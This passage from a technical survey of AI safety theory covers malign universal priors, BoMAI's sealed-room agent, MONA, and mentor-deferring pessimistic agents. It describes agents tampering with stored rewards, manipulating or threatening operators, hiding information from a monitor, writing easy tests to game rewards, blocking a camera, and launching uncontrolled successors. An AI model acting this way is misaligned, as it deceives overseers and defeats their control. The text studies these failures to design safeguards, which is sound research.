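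The inhabitants' program competes with the honest explanation, which simulates our universe and outputs what one particular camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but it takes many bits to specify one camera on one planet. The inhabitants can find the camera by reasoning about who would be worth influencing, so their program doesn't need to specify its location. They can also concentrate on people whose version of the prior favours them and on important decisions. Xu guesses that the first gives them a factor of a million to a billion and the second another factor of a thousand. Together these factors amount to 30 to 40 bits. An overall advantage of only 10 bits would give the inhabitants' program about 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, and no observation would change this ratio while both kept predicting correctly.

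Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies needn't be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the lie results from a plan that the inhabitants form and isn't written into the program. Another objection is that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program prints. Xu suggests that they could send their message through many likely channels at once, though this assumes that they can control some of them.

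The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the universal prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants, who live inside a program, can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. This blocks the argument in its literal form but leaves open whether the inhabitants could reason about the prior approximately. Any real machine would also use an approximation.

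Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the universe it predicts, so it has no reason to expect its data to come from a sensor attached to a predictor. It might explain why the data does come from one by supposing that somebody in another universe takes an interest in predictors, whereas we already know the source and need no such explanation. For the argument to work, Wyeth says, that other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rivals who want different things. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

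The error bound for Solomonoff induction limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. A rival with 1,000 times the honest program's weight can make one confident false prediction, adding about 10 bits of error, before the honest program overtakes it. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that the bound doesn't determine when this will happen, and one false prediction might be enough. The commenter adds that the inhabitants could lie only about actions that the agent is unlikely to take. This would work like a dogmatic prior for AIXI, which would never test a program that predicts hell for every action except the ones its inhabitants favour. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Wyeth suggests that a malign hypothesis could also give AIXI a lasting false belief about where its reward comes from, so it would appear to have learned the wrong goal.

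No theorem settles the matter, because the answer depends on whether one program is a few dozen bits longer than another. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, and there is no formal definition of a program that contains reasoners with aims. The lengths also depend on the universal machine. The mixing step that produces the dogmatic prior can also produce a universal prior that gives 99 per cent of its weight to the true environment, or one that gives 99 per cent to a program full of deceivers. The conjecture must therefore be about "natural" machines, and it can't be made mathematically precise until someone defines which machines are natural.

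## A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

AIXI has a reason to take over its reward signal because it values reward far into the future and can act on the world in which it will receive that reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a variant called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which values only near-term reward and stays in a sealed room during that time. They proved that, under one unusual assumption, BoMAI eventually has no incentive to influence the world outside the room. They call such an agent "unambitious".

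### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator, in episodes of m steps each. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again. BoMAI maximises the total reward of the current episode and gives no weight to later ones.

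Suppose an episode has 100 steps and helpful answers earn 0.8 per step, or 80 in total. At step 10, the agent could persuade the operator to leave the room and build a machine to press the reward keys forever. The agent would have collected 8 by then and would get nothing for the other 90 steps. The machine's rewards would come in later episodes, so they wouldn't count. Any other plan for the outside world fails for the same reason, because it can begin only after the door opens, when the agent has already received all the reward it is designed to maximize.

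Discounting would not separate the episodes as cleanly. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 100 steps away still have about 0.003 per cent of the total weight, which is enough to decide between plans that are otherwise equal.

The argument requires that no information leaves the room during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch a design in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The researchers think a large company could afford this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

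### Rewards stored in silicon

Even in a perfectly sealed room, the agent must believe that outside events can't affect its reward, and BoMAI has to learn its model of the world. Cohen and colleagues point out that the computer keeps the rewards of a finished episode in memory, which someone could later alter.

As with the meter and the camera, two models fit the agent's experience. In one, the reward is the number the operator types, and in the other it is the number the computer's memory holds some time later. An agent using the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changes the stored number to 1.

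Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model, not the diagram. They address this with a prior that makes the second kind of model improbable.

### A prior that penalises memory

Each of BoMAI's candidate models is a Turing machine that works in two phases. During an episode, it reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards, but it has only ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't print anything. Its prior weight falls with the amount of memory it needs during an episode:

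$$w(\nu)\propto\beta^{\ell}$$

The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller β means a harsher penalty. With β = 0.5, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight to about a millionth of what it would otherwise be. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues also penalise the machine's number of internal states, because doubling that number is equivalent to adding a cell of memory.

A model in which the reward is what the operator types can simulate only the room during an episode, then use the unlimited memory it has afterwards to compute what has happened elsewhere. A model in which the reward is what the memory holds next week must print that reward before the episode ends, so it has to compute next week's events with only ℓ cells.

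At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects the model with the highest posterior weight and plans as if it were true, whereas AIXI averages over all its models. In the discussion under his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen argues that using a single model also helps with the problem of malign priors, in which some models contain deceivers. The deceivers might take control of a mixture even if their models had a combined weight of only a fiftieth, but BoMAI uses only the most probable model. Christiano was not convinced, because that model could also contain deceivers.

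### Exploration by a human mentor

BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions and is not the same person as the operator. The probability that it does so is

$$p=\min(1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG})$$

IG is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects to learn from such an episode about the world and the mentor's policy. The constant η sets how readily the agent calls the mentor. In the earlier lamp example, the agent expected to gain 0.45 bits by looking. With η = 0.5, BoMAI would call the mentor about 22 per cent of the time for an expected gain of that size. Leaving exploration to a mentor avoids the danger of an agent that tries everything for itself.

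The theorems about BoMAI's performance assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates, and that the prior has finite entropy. The first theorem is that the sum of p² over all episodes has a finite expected value. When p is below 1, an episode with the mentor has an expected gain of p/η bits. Such an episode happens with probability p, so the agent expects to gain at least p²/η bits per episode. It starts with finite uncertainty, so these gains can't add up to infinity. Roughly speaking, p must fall faster than 1/√i, where i is the number of episodes so far.

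The bound can be enormous. It equals η times the entropy of the prior, divided by the joint prior weight of the true environment and mentor. With an η of 0.5, an entropy of 100 bits and a joint weight of 2⁻³⁰, the bound is about 54 billion, which would allow more than 5 trillion episodes in which the agent has a 10 per cent chance of calling the mentor.

The main performance theorem is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode is, in the limit, at least as high as the mentor's. Since the agent eventually expects to learn almost nothing more from the mentor, its chosen model must predict the results of the mentor's actions accurately. A separate theorem shows that the model also becomes accurate about the results of the agent's own actions. BoMAI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the model, so the model's estimate for the mentor's policy can't be higher. If both estimates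 are within 1 point of the true values, BoMAI's expected reward is at most 2 points below the mentor's, and this margin shrinks to zero as the model improves.

Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI will become vastly better than the mentor, because it draws every possible inference from what it observes.

### The assumption behind the safety theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward in it matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions have affected. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in influencing the outside world. The safety theorem is

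$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's model is always benign}\big)=1$$

The proof has three parts:

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour almost perfectly.
2. If β is small enough, the chosen model eventually needs no more memory than the true one. The probability of this approaches one as β approaches zero.
3. Every model that is this accurate but isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

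A model that satisfies the first two conditions must then be benign. Cohen and colleagues prove the first two parts but only assume the third, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption. They believe it because simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone. But a model also fails to be benign if its reward matches nothing recognisable in the real world, and it is less obvious why such a model would need extra memory.

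They looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. They measured memory by the width of the network's largest layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables that describe the task's state. For the three smallest tasks, with two to four variables, the widths were between 8 and 24. For the two largest, with 24 variables each, they were 400 and 1,600.

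The trend fits the assumption, but the evidence is weak. The two largest tasks are the same size, yet one took four times as much memory as the other, so difficulty must matter too. The networks also had to choose good actions, whereas the assumption is about models that predict. Cohen and colleagues "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They propose comparing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, as the outside world contains the room, but they found no existing data of this kind.

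The theorem also doesn't specify a safe value of β, and the smaller β is, the more evidence BoMAI needs before it prefers a true model that uses more cells than a crude one. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 more cells and the two are otherwise equally probable. BoMAI then needs 1,000 bits of evidence to prefer the true model if β = 0.5, and about 6,600 bits if β = 0.01.

The memory penalty replaced an earlier penalty on computing time. Christiano had pointed out that a model could avoid the earlier penalty by computing its predictions in advance and storing them in a table, so the honest model would overtake it only after an unimaginably large number of episodes. Cohen agreed and changed the prior.

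### What happens before the limit

Christiano objected more generally that a theorem about the limit may not need such a device. Whenever a false model leads the agent to tamper with something, that model predicts a different result from the true one, so the outcome counts against it. The agent can therefore make this mistake only finitely many times, though one successful attempt could be a catastrophe.

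Cohen replied that the aim was to prove that the agent's predictions about dangerous actions become harmless without the agent ever having to try them. Christiano answered that the theorem doesn't prove this stronger claim. The published theorem, like the draft they were discussing, allows any behaviour in the episodes before its limiting guarantee applies.

For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They argue that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this early on. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible, but nothing in the algorithm enforces that order. Having the mentor control more of the early episodes doesn't guarantee safety either, because the agent's predictions about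 its own behaviour are tested only when it acts.

### Persuasive answers and useful ones

BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai gives the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because the episode and its rewards end if the operator leaves for hospital. Letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode would partly solve this.

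Dai also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that, given long enough episodes and answers, the best way for the agent to get reward would be to manipulate the operator's mind. The agent might teach the operator a world view that implies being generous to it. It would have no incentive to influence what happened afterwards, but the operator might leave the room and spread that world view, which could do great harm. Cohen thought such a disaster was unlikely to happen as a side effect, because nothing would be optimising for it. The objection still persuaded Cohen to call the agent "unambitious" instead of "benign" in the paper's title.

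BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

They hope that people can correct bad answers by trial and error, since these mistakes shouldn't be catastrophic. If a proposal fails, a team can return with a better understanding of the problem, ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. Dai pointed out that this argument would also be designed to convince, so the team would need counter-arguments to it, and the number of episodes could grow exponentially. Dai also worried that if people kept blocking one form of manipulation and trying again, the agent would be more likely to eventually find a catastrophic one.

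Cohen and colleagues suggest two variants that might give more reliable answers. In the first, two agents in the room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens early. They hope that a clever opponent will usually refute false arguments. In the second, the agent's task is to improve the operator's predictions. After the conversation, the operator states how likely some event is, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happened. If the event happens, a stated probability of 90 per cent scores −0.15 bits and one of 50 per cent scores −1. The agent treats the record of outcomes as unaffected by its actions, so it has no reason to make the prediction come true.

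Like AIXI, BoMAI is impossible to run, because its candidates include simulations of the whole world. Even a practical version might be at a disadvantage. Christiano argued that someone who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

### Short-sighted training without a room

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies short-sightedness to systems that people can train. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action a with the highest value of

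$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where s is the current state, rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. No later reward affects how training treats the action. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the training objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning does give it that incentive. They also compare the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

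| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Writes tests that are too easy, then poor code | Gets a lower measured reward but writes better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hides clues to nationality in the summary | Ignores nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocks the camera and pushes in both blocks | Pushes in one block |

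The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had only two steps each. In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent described the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while MONA's didn't change.

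A monitor also penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, yet the agent still hid the information. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them.

The overseer must base its approval on a prediction of the outcome, not on the outcome itself. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model completed each application, and approval depended on how good the copy's decision was. The agent being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy responded to it. In the block task, an agent that optimised over more steps was more likely to block the camera.

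The theorem covers only what training rewards, so the trained network might still pursue a long deception for some other reason, such as a disposition it already had. The network also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it can cheat within a single step, for instance by writing code that just lists the expected test results. BoMAI has no other reason to pursue a long deception because it maximises the reward of its episode by definition, whereas training only encourages a network to behave as if it did.

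Short-sighted training can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They doubt that MONA could have learned such a move. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose failures people could still detect and correct.

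## Agents that hand control to a mentor when the situation is new

A sealed room keeps BoMAI's plans away from the outside world, but most useful work has to happen in that world, where an agent needs some other protection against mistakes it can't undo. It can't learn to avoid them by trial and error, because an agent that tries everything eventually tries whatever destroys it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that leaves anything that hasn't been done before to a trusted mentor. Because the agent avoids everything unprecedented, it also avoids bad outcomes that its designers couldn't list in advance.

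### Planning for the worst plausible model

Like AIXI, the agent gives every model of the world a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the weight, and ignores the rest. It values a policy at the lowest value the policy has in any of these models, and follows the policy for which this number is highest:

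$$\pi^{\beta}:=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

Here 𝓜ᵝₜ is the set of models the agent has kept at step t. Suppose the agent has three models and two possible courses of action.

| Model | Weight | Value of the familiar action | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

AIXI would average over the models, value the new action at about 0.82, and take it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, values the new action at 0.1, and takes the familiar one. With β = 0.85, it would keep only the first model and take the new action.

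An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so at every step it may let the mentor act. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. In the example, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent draws the first model 90 per cent of the time, and the mentor's advantage of 0.3 then exceeds the margin 15 per cent of the time, so the agent lets the mentor act about 13 per cent of the time. If the mentor takes the new action and it goes well, the agent gives the second model less weight and may later take the action itself.

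The agent also calls the mentor whenever the worst-case value of every policy is 0. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so this happens only finitely often.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's candidates include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They prove that, with probability one, the pessimistic policy's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero.

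The safety theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, not just its behaviour in the limit. It applies to any event E that a program can detect from the history and the latest action, within limits on time and memory that the designers choose. If E has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take the action that makes it happen, even if the designers don't know how to define E.

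The proof uses an environment μ_E that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter built their dogmatic prior from the same kind of threat, but here it protects people. Until E happens, μ_E predicts everything exactly as well as the true environment μ, so the ratio of their weights stays at its original value, c_E. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the agent can't have left it out of its set. The worst-case value of causing E is then 0, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. The weight of the true environment might fall by bad luck, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Putting these facts together gives

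$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose that μ has a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰ and that adding the threat about E to its program takes 10 bits, so c_E is about 1/1,000. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, 1 − β must be below about 10⁻¹⁴. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor control beforehand would help, because the agent would start with far more weight on the true environment. If that weight reached one half, 1 − β could be as high as about 5 in a million.

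The theorem covers only the action that completes E. Cohen notes in a forum post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that taking an action which will eventually cause E is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to that too. But recognising such an action takes more computation, which may exceed the limits the designers chose.

Pessimism may also prevent wireheading. An agent might have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses. If a pessimistic agent keeps both models, it values seizing the keyboard no more highly than it would under the first model alone, where the reward would be low because the operators would be very dissatisfied. Cohen expects that preventing wireheading takes much less pessimism than the general theorem requires. The argument is informal, and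 Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter.

### What pessimism leaves open

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, but found a counterexample. In it, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5, so its average reward is 0.75 per step. For any level of pessimism β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it can do better than its mentor.

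The example also shows a risk, which is that the agent can bring its mentor close to an event that the mentor would probably never have approached alone. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices favour heads. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause E, but with the agent involved, E happens with probability one. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably doesn't take the final step that causes E, so the mentor must usually take it.

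The agent is also impractical to run except with very simple sets of models, and the theorems give no date by which it will perform as well as its mentor. In the forum post, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that at a safe level of pessimism it may never become much better than a human. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about a 99 per cent pessimistic agent, because they think people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. A commenter on the post observed that extreme circumstances could not lead such a conservative agent to take extreme action. The mentor would have to respond to an unprecedented emergency.

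Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple model that fits the past but under which the plan does badly.

### Learning from an adviser which actions are safe

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, took a separate approach to avoiding traps and obtained a bound on regret, which includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. However, the bound requires a much simpler setting, with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about how the world and the adviser behave.

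In every state, the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and it must take a long-term optimal action with probability at least ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. For example, if every action is safe, an adviser that chooses at random qualifies.

The agent chooses its policies by Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because the adviser never takes unsafe actions. If not, the agent delegates the step to the adviser and watches.

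For example, suppose a robot wants to use a lift. Under its first hypothesis, the adviser sometimes takes the lift, and under its second, the adviser never does. The robot delegates the choice to the adviser. If the adviser takes the lift, the second hypothesis is false, and the robot can use the lift from then on. Each time the adviser takes the stairs instead, the first hypothesis becomes less probable.

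The number of delegations stays limited because there is only a finite amount to learn, as with BoMAI's calls to its mentor. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise a far-fetched danger could make it delegate forever. With N hypotheses, the probability that it discards the true one is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9 per cent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

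As the discount factor γ approaches 1, Kosoy's bound on regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the agent plans about 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret falls to a tenth, and the bound on delegations rises about tenfold. Cohen and Hutter's agent is only guaranteed to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's approaches the best possible performance even if its adviser doesn't.

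Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that an agent can't always become independent of its mentor. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the chances for each step. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at each step therefore has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either constantly asks for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned if no mistake were fatal.

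The follow-up *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this positive result to agents that also seek reward, in worlds with infinitely many states. It assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learned in one state roughly holds in similar ones. The agent asks for help when the current state resembles nothing it has seen. Its average regret and its rate of asking both fall to zero, but the bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in which states can differ. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret would take about 4 million times as many steps.

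Plaut and colleagues also point out a weakness in the reward guarantee of Cohen and Hutter's agent. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee concerns only the agent's future from its present position, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still satisfy it.

### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed a simpler pessimistic agent for general environments in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Like AIXI, it maximises ordinary expected reward, with no set of worst cases. It is cautious because it falsely believes that very negative rewards are possible. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's mixture ξ also contains environments that give a reward of −L, where L is a large number such as 999.

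After receiving good rewards for a long time, the agent expects them to continue, so it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose, like an employee whose salary is too good to risk. Only the size of the possible gain relative to the possible loss matters, so the agent would behave the same way if it considered rewards from 0 to 1 possible and the real ones always lay between 0.999 and 1.

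Control passes to a mentor in two cases:

1. The expected value of the agent's best policy is −1 or lower. A mentor then chooses the next action, and the agent checks again at the following step.
2. A random draw calls for exploration, which happens at step t with probability t^(−1/3). A mentor then acts for about ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps in a row.

At all other times the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value. There can be several mentors, and the agent picks each one for exploration with a fixed probability.

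Random exploration is necessary because the agent may otherwise never discover that a mentor's strategy brings more reward. Each period of mentor control has to be long, because the strategy may bring more reward only after many steps. With γ = 0.99, a period lasts about 230 steps by the millionth step, and the agent acts for about 100 steps between periods, so the mentors are in control roughly 70 per cent of the time. Their share falls to about 26 per cent by the billionth step and 4 per cent by the trillionth.

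### How the agent recognises something new

The agent judges for itself how new a situation is, using stopping complexity, a measure introduced by Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain this measure in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit number N" needs a longer message as N grows, but "take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't yet know that the bridge comes next.

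A program can read an agent's history as it unfolds and halt at some moment. The stopping complexity of that moment is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly then. The moment an agent sends its first email has low stopping complexity, because "halt at the first email" is a short instruction. The moment it sends an email in the middle of thousands usually has higher stopping complexity, because the program has to contain that email's number or some other way to identify it.

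Ebtekar and Cohen also assign each moment a stopping probability, which is the chance that a program written by flipping coins halts at exactly that moment. Short programs contribute most to this probability, so it is high at simple milestones. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to less than one. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more, however long the agent lives.

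Stopping probability affects the agent's decisions through the universal prior. For every program that halts at some moment, the mixture contains environments that behave normally until then and give −L forever afterwards. If the moment is now, nothing in the history counts against these environments. The agent must therefore give some probability p to permanent −L starting at once, and p is at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability. The future is worth exactly −L if this happens and at most 1 if it doesn't, so

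$$V\ \le\ (1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)\ =\ 1-(L+1)\,p$$

This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the agent hands control to a mentor if it believes the chance is at least 0.002. An agent that expected no reward below 0 would hardly react to the same belief, since the belief would lower the value of its future by at most 0.002.

The calculation also applies to the moment just after an action. If an action would complete something sufficiently new, its value is −1 or lower. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

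The false belief doesn't keep the agent helpless forever. Every step without a negative reward counts against environments that predicted one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or lower is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰ for the true environment, this limit is about 2.1 million steps over the agent's whole lifetime. It grows in proportion to L, so a more cautious agent may need its mentors for much longer.

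### How well it performs

The capability theorem compares the agent's value at each step with that of its best mentor, ignoring mentors it rarely picks. The shortfall is the amount by which the agent falls behind, or zero if it is ahead. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than T^(2/3) log T. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3+ε) for any ε > 0. They also show that the number of steps with a shortfall above any fixed size grows no faster than this.

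Squaring gives small shortfalls less weight. By a standard inequality, the theorem also implies that the total unsquared shortfall grows no faster than about T^(5/6), so the average shortfall goes to zero with or without squaring. Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent had only one mentor and no such bound.

However, the constants in the bound are very large. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below T. For a single mentor and the same values of L, γ and w(μ) as before, that takes about 7 × 10²³ steps, and doubling L multiplies the time by about 64. The agent may learn much faster than the bound requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The theorem also compares agent and mentor from the agent's present position, so it has the weakness that Plaut and colleagues identified.

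### The first time and the hundredth

The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does this. There is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. If the mentors would never cause a certain catastrophe, and a short enough program can recognise it, the agent never causes it either.

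This guarantee is certain, whereas Cohen and Hutter's holds only with high probability. It also doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. But every extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L. If E takes 30 bits to recognise and C is 20, L must be about 10¹⁵. For the same γ and w(μ) as before, the limit on how many steps the agent hands over for safety then rises to about 2 × 10¹⁸.

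The protection weakens each time E happens. Halting at the nth occurrence requires a program that contains the number n, which takes more bits as n grows. The optimising policy can cause the nth occurrence only if

$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1)\ >\ L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If L equals the minimum, the right-hand side is 1 and the theorem covers only the first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the theorem covers the first 36. Covering the first 1,000 requires L to be about 100,000 times the minimum.

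Designers want this for routine actions, because an agent that treated its thousandth email like its first would never become independent. It is more worrying for actions that are safe only under some conditions. If a mentor opens a reactor's emergency valve once, during a supervised test, the event "the valve opens" has a precedent, and the agent might then open the valve in normal operation. The narrower event "the valve opens outside a test" still has no precedent, but it takes more bits to describe and so needs a larger L.

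### What the handcuffs don't cover

Designers can't check whether L is large enough. C depends on the universal machine, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove only that C exists. A program that recognises E would give an upper limit for K(E), but the method is attractive mainly because it covers catastrophes for which nobody has written one. The program must also work from the agent's own history. Recognising that a chemical will poison a city in ten years might require a detailed model of chemistry and people, which could make K(E) very large.

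Like AIXI, the agent is incomputable. It could use Cohen and Hutter's narrower class, which covers only events a program can recognise within set limits, but the algorithm would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks may approximate the universal prior well enough to adapt the idea. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth suggests detecting inputs unlike those in the training data as a rougher substitute for pessimism. Wyeth acknowledges that critics can easily find flaws in safety schemes of this kind, but thinks the theory is moving towards designs people could build.

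Stopping complexity also doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. The first cure for a disease may be as easy to describe as the first release of a poison, so an L large enough to block the poison would also block the cure, unless a mentor finds it. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't surpass its mentors' performance if doing so counts as a simple new event. Permanently losing unprecedented successes could be a serious drawback. A smaller problem is that, with a large L, the agent might call a mentor at step 2²⁰ even if nothing unusual is happening, because that step number has a short description.

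More adventurous mentors would allow more successes, but the guarantee depends on how safe the mentors are. A mentor needs to know only one safe action, rather than recognise every dangerous one. Even this may be hard for a mentor who takes over partway through a plan they didn't choose. For example, a surgeon who takes over an operation they would never have begun may have no safe way to finish it. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors to remain safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

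The optimising policy also plans as if no mentor will take over, much as a safely interruptible agent ignores future interruptions. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust than an off switch, because the agent itself triggers the handover and a mentor can respond to an unexpected failure by redirecting the agent or shutting it down.

The agent might build a successor AI that pursues the same rewards without the false belief in −L. When a mentor later takes over the original agent, the successor may already be running elsewhere, and the mentor may be unable to stop it. Ebtekar and Cohen leave this problem open. Under their theorem, the agent would not launch the first successor if no mentor ever launched one and a short enough program could recognise the launch. But mentors who write software may start new programs every day, and a program that can tell an unsafe successor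 from an ordinary program might have to be very long.

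## Imitating a trusted human and staying close to the imitation

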